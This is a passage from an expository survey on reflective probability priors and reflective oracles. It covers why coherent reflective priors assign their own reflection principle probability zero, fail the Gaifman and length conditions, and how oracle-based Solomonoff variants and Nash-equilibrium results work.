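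A reflective prior satisfies every instance of the reflection principle, and the language can state all of these instances in one sentence by referring to sentences by their numbers. Let K be the sentence "P is coherent, and for every sentence A and all rational a and b, if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1". The second half of K is the *inner reflection principle*. K is true of every coherent prior that satisfies the reflection principle, but each of these priors assigns K probability 0.

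The proof uses a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "P(L) < 1". Cieśliński and colleagues use essentially the same sentence to show that Factivity and Necessitation are inconsistent.

1. If P(L) were below 1, the prior would be certain that it was, by reflection. It would then be certain of L, so P(L) would be 1. Therefore P(L) = 1.
2. Now consider any complete theory that contains K. According to K, the symbol P is coherent and obeys the inner reflection principle, so the reasoning of step 1 goes through inside the theory. The theory therefore contains "P(L) = 1", which is equivalent to "not L".
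3. So K implies "not L", and P(K) is at most P("not L"). But P(L) = 1, so "not L" has probability 0, and so does K.

The prior therefore cannot treat the principle as a hypothesis and come to accept it through evidence. Restricting K to fewer sentences helps only if it leaves out sentences such as L, since step 2 applies the inner principle only to L.

Coherence alone causes no such problem. If the axioms are true of the ordinary natural numbers, the fixed-point proof can be repeated using only priors that are certain that P is coherent. Interpreting P as a coherent prior makes "P is coherent" true, so the second condition still holds. A reflective prior can therefore be certain of its own coherence.

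A coherent prior can also give K probability 1 if it does not satisfy the reflection principle. For example, suppose the symbol P stands for a reflective prior, and a new prior gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true under this interpretation, including K. But P describes the reflective prior, not the new one, which assigns only the values 0 and 1.

A reflective prior is certain of a looser inner principle for each sentence taken separately. For any fixed A, a and b and any margin e > 0, it is certain that if a < P(A) < b, then P("a − e < P(A) < b + e") > 1 − e. If the true value of P(A) is outside the closed interval from a to b, the prior is certain that the condition a < P(A) < b is false. If the true value is inside the closed interval, the prior is certain that P(A) lies in the wider interval, and therefore certain that this claim has a probability above 1 − e. This doesn't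 make the prior certain of the general statement about all sentences. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* lists Christiano's question of whether a coherent prior could satisfy some weaker form of reflection and also assign a high probability to satisfying it.

Yudkowsky hoped that the theorem would help with a problem facing AI systems that build their own successors. A formal system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, so an AI that required such a proof would have to make each successor weaker than itself. He warned in his announcement that nobody had yet worked out whether probabilistic reflection removes this obstacle. The low probability of K makes a simple solution less likely, because K is the general claim that would justify trusting the probabilities the prior assigns to statements about its own values.

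### The Gaifman condition fails

For any specific margin, a reflective prior assigns probability 1 to the statement that its values lie within that margin, but it does not assign probability 1 to the general statement covering all margins. In the earlier example of G with threshold 0.3, the prior is certain, for each particular n, that P(G) is within 1/n of 0.3. The Gaifman condition then requires certainty that this holds for every n.

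But the prior gives probability 0.3 to G, and G implies that P(G) is strictly below 0.3. If G is true, then 1/n is smaller than the gap between P(G) and 0.3 once n is large enough. The prior therefore gives probability at least 0.3 to there being an n for which P(G) is not within 1/n of 0.3, so the general law has probability at most 0.7 instead of 1.

For L, the failure is as large as possible. The prior assigns L probability 1, so for each n it is certain that P(L) is above 1 − 1/n. But being certain of L also makes it certain that P(L) is below 1. The statement "P(L) is above 1 − 1/n for every n" therefore has probability 0, although each of its instances has probability 1. Campbell-Moore points out that this construction "badly" fails the Gaifman condition.

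The argument uses only coherence and reflection, so it applies to every coherent, reflective prior. The sentences to which such a prior assigns probability 1 are ω-inconsistent, like the theory RKσ of Cieśliński and colleagues. These sentences can be true together only in models with non-standard numbers, where P(L) is less than 1 by an *infinitesimal*, a positive amount smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n.

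One participant in the discussion suggested interpreting the infinitesimals by imagining a reasoner that computes an endless series of approximations to its prior, with the symbol P describing the behaviour of the whole series. The approximations for L might be 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Each is below 1, but they eventually exceed any fixed number below 1. This makes the prior's beliefs about L easier to understand, but the participant offered it as an intuition, and it does not restore the Gaifman condition.

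Reflection also prevents a prior from concentrating on individual theories. Let A be any sentence with positive probability, and choose a rational number p between one third and two thirds of P(A). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence B that is equivalent to "A, and P(B) < p". If P(B) were above p, the prior would assign probability 1 to "P(B) > p", so P(B) would be 0, a contradiction. If P(B) were below p, the prior would assign probability 1 to "P(B) < p", so P(B) would equal P(A), which is greater than p, again a contradiction. So P(B) = p, and B splits the probability of A into two parts, each at most two thirds of P(A).

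Every complete theory that contains A contains either B or "A and not B". We can divide whichever of these it contains in the same way, and keep going. After twenty divisions, the remaining sentence has a probability of at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003. This bound approaches zero as the divisions continue, so every complete theory has probability zero. The mixture that Hutter and colleagues built gives positive weights to selected interpretations, each of which determines a complete theory, so it cannot satisfy reflection however we order or weight the list.

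### The length bound fails too

A coherent, reflective prior conflicts with the length bound because it gives "not L" probability 0. Yet "not L" is true, since P(L) is 1. It is also consistent with the axioms, because both hold in a model where the symbol P stands for the reflective prior. A coherent, reflective prior is therefore always dogmatic. Earlier, giving up non-dogmatism made it possible to satisfy the Gaifman condition, but a reflective prior has neither property.

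A series of liar-type sentences shows that exempting sentences with probability zero does not weaken the length bound enough. For each n, let Gₙ be provably equivalent to "P(Gₙ) < r", where r = 2^(−2ⁿ).

1. The probability of Gₙ is exactly r, by the same argument as for the threshold 0.3.
2. Gₙ is consistent with the axioms and with every sentence of which the prior is certain. There are only countably many such sentences, so a random complete theory contains all of them with probability 1. It contains Gₙ with probability r, which is positive, so some complete theory contains Gₙ and all of them.
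3. Gₙ is short. A fixed formula can define the function 2^(−2ⁿ), and only the numeral for n changes. The diagonal lemma also inserts the numeral for the number of a formula. If we write numerals in a binary notation, this at most multiplies the length of the formula by a constant. The length of Gₙ is therefore at most c + d log n bits for some constants c and d.
4. The length bound requires P(Gₙ) to be at least a constant times 2^(−c)/n^d. But r shrinks much faster than any power of 1/n, so for large n, Gₙ has less probability than the bound demands.

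Suppose c is 1,000, d is 20 and the constant in the length bound is 1. At n = 10 there is no conflict, because Gₙ has probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ and the bound requires only about 2⁻¹⁰⁶⁶. The conflict begins at n = 11, where the probability is 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸ and the bound requires about 2⁻¹⁰⁶⁹. At n = 20, the probability is 2^(−1,048,576), while the bound has only fallen to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸⁶.

The argument resembles the Berry argument, which Demski's prior survived because it can be wrong about its own values. Reflection removes this way out.

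A weaker bound doesn't help either, however quickly it falls with length. Suppose each consistent sentence of length n must have probability at least w(n), where w is any positive, decreasing, computable function with rational values. Let r be half of w(n). For large n, the sentence Gₙ is shorter than n bits, so its probability must be at least w(n), but under reflection it can be at most half that.

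Coherence, reflection and the length bound therefore cannot all hold, but any two of them can.

| Properties that hold | Example | How the third fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and the length bound | Demski's prior | It gives positive probability to false claims about its own values |
| Coherence and reflection | The prior from the fixed-point theorem | It gives Gₙ a probability of only 2^(−2ⁿ) |
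| Reflection and the length bound | Probability 1 for every sentence | It gives contradictions probability 1 |

The example in the last row satisfies reflection because it assigns probability 1 to every claim, including every claim about probabilities. It is useless to a reasoner, so the practical choice is between the first two rows.

The conflict concerns only sentences that contain the symbol P. A coherent, reflective prior can agree with Demski's prior on every other sentence. In the discussion of the theorem, Demski contrasted reflective priors with his own, which gives positive probability to the inconsistency of its axioms. One of the theorem's authors replied that their formalism does too.

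To prove this, we repeat the fixed-point argument using only the coherent priors that agree with Demski's on those sentences. This smaller space is still convex and compact, so we mainly need to check that f(P) is never empty. Any finite part of R(P) restricts the probabilities of only finitely many sentences, so we can satisfy it by defining the symbol P with a finite table of rational numbers. Adding this definition doesn't change the probability of any sentence without the symbol. By compactness, some prior in the smaller space therefore assigns probability 1 to every sentence in R(P). The resulting fixed point satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences and the length bound for every sentence that doesn't contain P.

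## Can a length-based prior include reasoners that use the same prior?

Reflection conflicts with the length bound when the hypotheses are sentences, but when they are machines, a length-based prior can be right about its own predictions and can even give positive weight to machines that use them. Solomonoff's M cannot do this, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute M's predictions. A prior can do it if its machines can consult a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of machines, including machines that consult it.

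### Why M leaves out reasoners that use M

In one sense, M is among the hypotheses it dominates, because a program can approximate M(x) from below. But a reasoner that uses M needs the probability that the next bit is 1, which is the ratio of M(x1) to M(x). Estimates of this ratio can go down as well as up, and no program can compute it to a requested accuracy. A world whose behavior depends on M's predictions can therefore fall outside M's hypotheses.

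Suppose a predictor's hypotheses could compute its forecasts. One of them would do the opposite of each forecast, outputting 1 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability of 1/2 or less, and 0 otherwise. As in Putnam's argument, the predictor would give the first n bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But if the hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, dominance requires that probability to be at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for every n, which fails from the 101st bit onwards.

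More computing power does not let a predictor include reasoners like itself among its hypotheses. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out that a predictor needs a halting box to avoid getting stuck on programs that loop forever, but a halting box works only on programs that don't use one. The predictor is therefore always more powerful than its hypotheses. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) notes that the same gap remains with any oracle whose answers are deterministic.

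If programs can query an oracle, it can't always return a program's output when the program halts and an arbitrary bit when it loops. A program could query the oracle for the program's own output and then print the opposite bit. This program always halts, so the oracle has to return the bit it prints, but whichever bit the oracle returns, the program prints the other one.

### How a reflective oracle answers

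The machines in this construction can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A question to O names a machine T, an input x and a rational number p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability above p. If T always halts with a 0 or a 1, the rules are:

- O answers "yes" if the probability is above p.
- O answers "no" if the probability is below p.
- O may give either answer if the probability is exactly p, and may choose at random.

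T may itself consult O, even about T. Suppose T queries O on whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if O answers "yes" and 1 if O answers "no". If O always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, because T would always output 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". But if O answers "yes" half the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and O may answer at random when there is a tie. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that every reflective oracle must answer this question with even odds.

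Some machines may never halt. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. O must answer "yes" for every p below 0.3 and "no" for every p above 0.5. In the version Kusum uses, O's answers also switch from "yes" to "no" at a single point between 0.3 and 0.5. In effect, O divides the 0.2 probability of running forever between the two outputs.

### Why such an oracle exists

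*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proves that reflective oracles exist by applying the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, as in the proof for reflective priors. Each point in the space consists of a list of the probabilities that the oracle answers "yes" to each question and a list of values, one for each machine, meant to be the probability that the machine outputs 1.

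From any such point, they define a set of permitted revisions. The revised answer to a question must be "yes" if the machine's listed value is above p and "no" if it is below p, and can be anything if the two are equal. To revise a machine's value, they look one step ahead in its computation:

- After an ordinary step, the machine takes the value of the machine it has become.
- After a coin toss, it takes the average of the values for the two results.
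- After a question to the oracle, it takes the average for the two answers, weighted by their listed probabilities.
- If it halts, its value is its output.

Because ties can be resolved freely, each point's set of permitted revisions is convex and the graph of the revision map is closed, so some point is a permitted revision of itself. At that point, the answers agree with the values, and each value agrees with the next step of the computation. By induction on the number of steps, a machine's value is at least the probability that it outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0. If the machine always halts with a 0 or a 1, these bounds are equal, so its value is the probability that it outputs 1.

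This proof does not construct an oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approach one in the limit. At stage k, their search considers only the first k questions and rounds the answer probabilities to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the machines for k steps and checks whether the answers already break a rule. If they don't, it looks for a refinement at stage k + 1, and if no refinement works, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many options, and the rounded answers of a true reflective oracle always pass the check. The search therefore settles on an answer to each question, to any desired accuracy, though nobody can tell in general when it has.

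### The prior over oracle machines

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor use the oracle to build a version of Solomonoff's prior. Each hypothesis is a machine that reads the bits seen so far and outputs only the next one. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains that the oracle then only has to answer questions about one bit at a time, and that multiplying the answers gives the probability of any finite string.

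A machine T that may run forever needs a replacement N that always halts. N works as follows:

1. Ask O whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and toss a fair coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
3. If it lands tails, go back to step 1 with 3/4 in place of 1/2 after "yes", or 1/4 after "no", and keep halving the interval in this way.

For example, suppose T always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The answers are "no" at 1/2, "yes" at 1/4, "no" at 3/8, "no" at 5/16 and "yes" at 9/32. N outputs 1 at the second question with probability 1/4 and at the fifth with probability 1/32. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the answers are the binary digits of 0.3, so these probabilities and the later ones add up to 0.3. If T sometimes runs forever, N still outputs each bit with at least the probability that T does.

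The prior's prediction after a string x comes from a sampler:

1. Draw a machine at random, with shorter machines more likely, and construct its replacement N.
2. Use N to generate a string as long as x. If the result differs from x, return to step 1.
3. If it matches, output N's next bit.

The second step performs Bayesian updating. If the observed data are ten zeros, a machine that prints only zeros always passes, while a fair coin flipped for each bit passes on average once in 1,024 attempts.

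The result is a full probability measure because every replacement assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In the toy machine from the first section, the program that fell silent after one 0 had weight 1/8, so the weights of 00 and 01 added up to 5/8 instead of 3/4. If the oracle gave this program a 0.3 chance of continuing with a 1, then 00 would have probability 1/2 + 0.0875 and 01 would have probability 1/8 + 0.0375, which add up to 3/4. The oracle supplies the missing 1/8 without anyone having to find out which programs are silent.

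The sampler uses only coin tosses and the oracle, so it is an oracle machine and has a positive weight in its own mixture. When it draws its own code, it queries the oracle about that code instead of simulating itself. Suppose its own code has weight 1/1000, and the other machines contribute 0.4 to the probability that the first bit is 1. The total probability q then satisfies q = q/1000 + 0.4, so q is about 0.4004.

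A commenter on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* notes that this sampler requires weights that a program can compute to any accuracy. It therefore cannot weight a machine by 2 to the power of minus the length of its *shortest* description, because no program can compute that length. Leike and colleagues instead define the mixture directly and use the oracle to fill in its missing probability. The commenter says that Leike and colleagues' construction, properly formalised, covers the shortest-description weights, which Kusum uses.

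The prior dominates every hypothesis in its class, including itself, so its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever an oracle machine generates the data. One such machine outputs whichever bit has the lower probability under the prior. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor show that the prior then gives 1 a probability of 1/2. This is correct because the oracle answers randomly when the two bits are tied, which makes the next bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

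One could try to restore the contradiction with a machine that estimates the forecast to within 0.01 and does the opposite of whatever the estimate favours. If its estimates were the same every time, the machine would print a fixed sequence, and the earlier argument would apply. So the estimates must vary at random, which is possible because they come from the oracle's answers.

### A machine that waits for a low probability

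A machine modeled on the liar-type sentences of the previous section shows the contrast with sentences most clearly. Suppose machine D has weight 1/1024, and the other machines contribute 0.0005 to the mixture's probability of a 1. D queries the oracle on whether the mixture's probability of a 1 is above 0.001, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

| How often the oracle answers "yes" | Probability that D outputs 1 | Mixture's probability of a 1 | Do the answers obey the rules? |
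|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | about 0.0015 | No, it is above 0.001 |
| Always | 0 | 0.0005 | No, it is below 0.001 |
| 48.8% of the time | 0.512 | 0.001 | Yes, it is a tie |

Only the last row is possible. D has to contribute 0.0005 to the mixture's probability of a 1, and its weight is 1/1024, so D must give a 1 probability 0.0005 × 1024 = 0.512. If a 1 then appears, D's weight rises from 1/1024 to 1/2, because D accounts for half of the probability the mixture gave it.

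The probability of the liar-type sentence Gₙ was both the weight assigned to it based on its length and the quantity that the sentence described. Reflection forced this probability down to the threshold, which could be far below the minimum that the length bound required. D's weight and its output probability are separate numbers, so however far we lower the threshold, D keeps its weight of 1/1024 while its output probability adjusts.

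Sentences cannot adjust in this way, because each one is true or false in every complete theory, so its probability can change only if weight moves between theories. A machine, however, can output 1 half the time and still be one hypothesis with a fixed weight. If the other machines already contribute more than the threshold, D outputs 0 and no tie is needed. This happens in the full prior at very low thresholds, because the machine that tosses a fair coin has a positive weight.

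### Learning part of a pattern

Including its own forecasts also helps the prior learn. In one example, every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Kusum recounts a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who use M's forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits so that M never fully learns the repetition. At infinitely many even-numbered places, the probability M gives the correct bit is at least a fixed amount below 1.

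Kusum shows that the reflective prior learns this pattern whatever the odd-numbered bits are. The proof compares the prior with a hypothesis that repeats the previous bit at even-numbered places and copies the prior's forecast at odd-numbered ones. An oracle machine can do both, so this hypothesis has some weight 2^(−c). The hypothesis and the prior give each odd-numbered bit the same probability, so those bits don't affect the comparison. By dominance, the prior's total logarithmic loss on the even-numbered bits is at most c bits. If c is 50, the prior can give the correct even-numbered bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 50 times.

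M has no such hypothesis to compare itself with, because its programs cannot copy its forecasts. Normalisation repairs this particular failure, but it is an open question whether normalised M also learns partial patterns that involve chance. The reflective prior does learn them. Suppose a computable rule gives only a range for the probability of the next bit, and this range may depend on the earlier bits. If the data follow the rule, the prior's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the range is at most about 35.

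The prior is also calibrated on every sequence, including those that no oracle machine can generate. For example, when it gives a 1 a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion of 1s approaches that range. This holds as long as such forecasts keep occurring and those near the ends of the range are given less weight.

### Reasoners who predict each other

Game theorists face a version of the same problem. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano suppose that both players are programs that know each other's code. If each simulates the other, neither finishes. If each could predict the other's fixed choice, the loser would switch. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, each player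 chooses heads with probability 1/2.

With a reflective oracle, each player can treat the other as an ordinary part of the world. To choose between two actions worth 0.7 and 0.4 on average, a player considers a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. A "yes" means the first action is better. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and its random answers produce the mixed strategies of game theory. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium.

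Learning the other players' strategies is harder. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each responds optimally to its own beliefs and gives the others' actual strategies positive probability, which they called a *grain of truth*. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

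Leike and colleagues give a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their class contains the strategy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever" for every t, as well as "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever". For any beliefs about which of these strategies the other player is using, the class contains a best response. This is no longer true if we add "copy the other player's last move" to the class.

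The strategies that machines can compute with a reflective oracle form a much larger class of this kind. It contains every computable strategy and optimal strategies for priors over the class, and a program can approach all of them in the limit. But Leike and colleagues show that a grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know which game they are playing. In their example, two Bayesian players play matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. Neither experiments, because each player's prior makes it nearly certain that any deviation would end its rewards forever.

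*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. Each player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, which makes the player explore. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game where all players do this, the probability that a given player is within any fixed margin of its best response approaches 1 over time.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, because it concentrated on Thompson sampling. They supply the missing result for ordinary Bayesian players who know the game. They find it surprising that mixed equilibria arise, since nothing requires a Bayesian to randomise. They also construct an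 agent that has consistent beliefs about its own future actions and uses those beliefs instead of planning.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* contrasts reflective oracles with an infinite hierarchy of oracles, each of which can judge only the machines below it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence (2025)* calls the reflective version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated. The reflective version's optimal actions are easier to approximate than those of AIXI, for which no comparable result exists. The paper also considers the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

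### Many oracles

More than one oracle can satisfy the rules. Let S be a machine that queries the oracle about whether S outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The oracle is correct if it always answers "yes", always answers "no", or answers at random with even odds, because S's output then matches the answer in the first two cases and has probability exactly 1/2 of being 1 in the third. The handstand sentence had the same three solutions. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game is produced by some reflective oracle. For example, if two drivers must choose the same side of the road, one oracle makes both drive on the left and another makes both drive on the right.

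This dependence on the choice of oracle is worse than M's dependence on the universal machine, because any two versions of M dominate each other, while two reflective priors may not. Take infinitely many copies of S, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The existence theorem lets us fix some of an oracle's answers in advance and choose the rest to fit, so for any infinite binary sequence, there is a reflective oracle whose answers about these copies spell out that sequence. A short machine can read the sequence from the oracle, so the prior based on that oracle gives it positive probability. But any one prior gives positive probability to only countably many individual sequences. So for every reflective oracle, there is another whose prior gives positive probability to a sequence that has probability zero under the first oracle's prior.

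The results about games assume that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe this oracle as selecting a commonly known solution to the players' beliefs about one another. Sharing an oracle seems a substantial assumption, since the oracle also determines which equilibrium they play.

### What the oracle adds about mathematics

The reflective prior can represent complete theories that extend Peano arithmetic, whereas M gives the set of these theories weight zero. For example, a machine can take its earlier decisions about sentences as input and search for a proof or refutation of the next sentence from those decisions and the Peano axioms. It outputs 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a refutation. If neither exists, it runs forever, and the oracle supplies the missing probability.

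The replacement for this machine never makes an inconsistent choice, so it prints a complete theory with probability 1. By Gaifman's representation theorem, its output probabilities define a coherent prior over the sentences of arithmetic. The machine has a short description, so the reflective prior gives it a fairly large weight.

But the rules don't specify what probability the oracle should give undecidable sentences. For "Peano arithmetic is consistent", the search never ends, and the oracle may give the sentence any probability from 0 to 1. The resulting prior need not be non-dogmatic, let alone meet the length bound.

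Leike and colleagues prove that, for similar reasons, reflective oracles are not a substitute for a halting box. Take a reflective oracle that a program can approach in the limit, and suppose that some machine could use it to decide halting. Another machine could then estimate, to within 1/3, how likely the oracle is to answer "yes" when asked whether that second machine outputs 1, and output the opposite of the answer its estimate favors. Because its output would be fixed, the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

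A prior based on such an oracle therefore gives the halting box probability zero, as M does. If it gave the full list of the box's answers a positive probability, then after enough correct answers it would predict the rest with confidence, and a machine could use its predictions to decide halting. Some other reflective oracles encode these answers, by the construction with copies of S, but no program can approach those oracles even in the limit.

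Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out that the real world contains no reflective oracles. An oracle machine can find out the exact output probabilities of any other machine in its class, however long that machine takes to run. Real predictors have to predict one another while still uncertain about the mathematical facts that determine what each will do.
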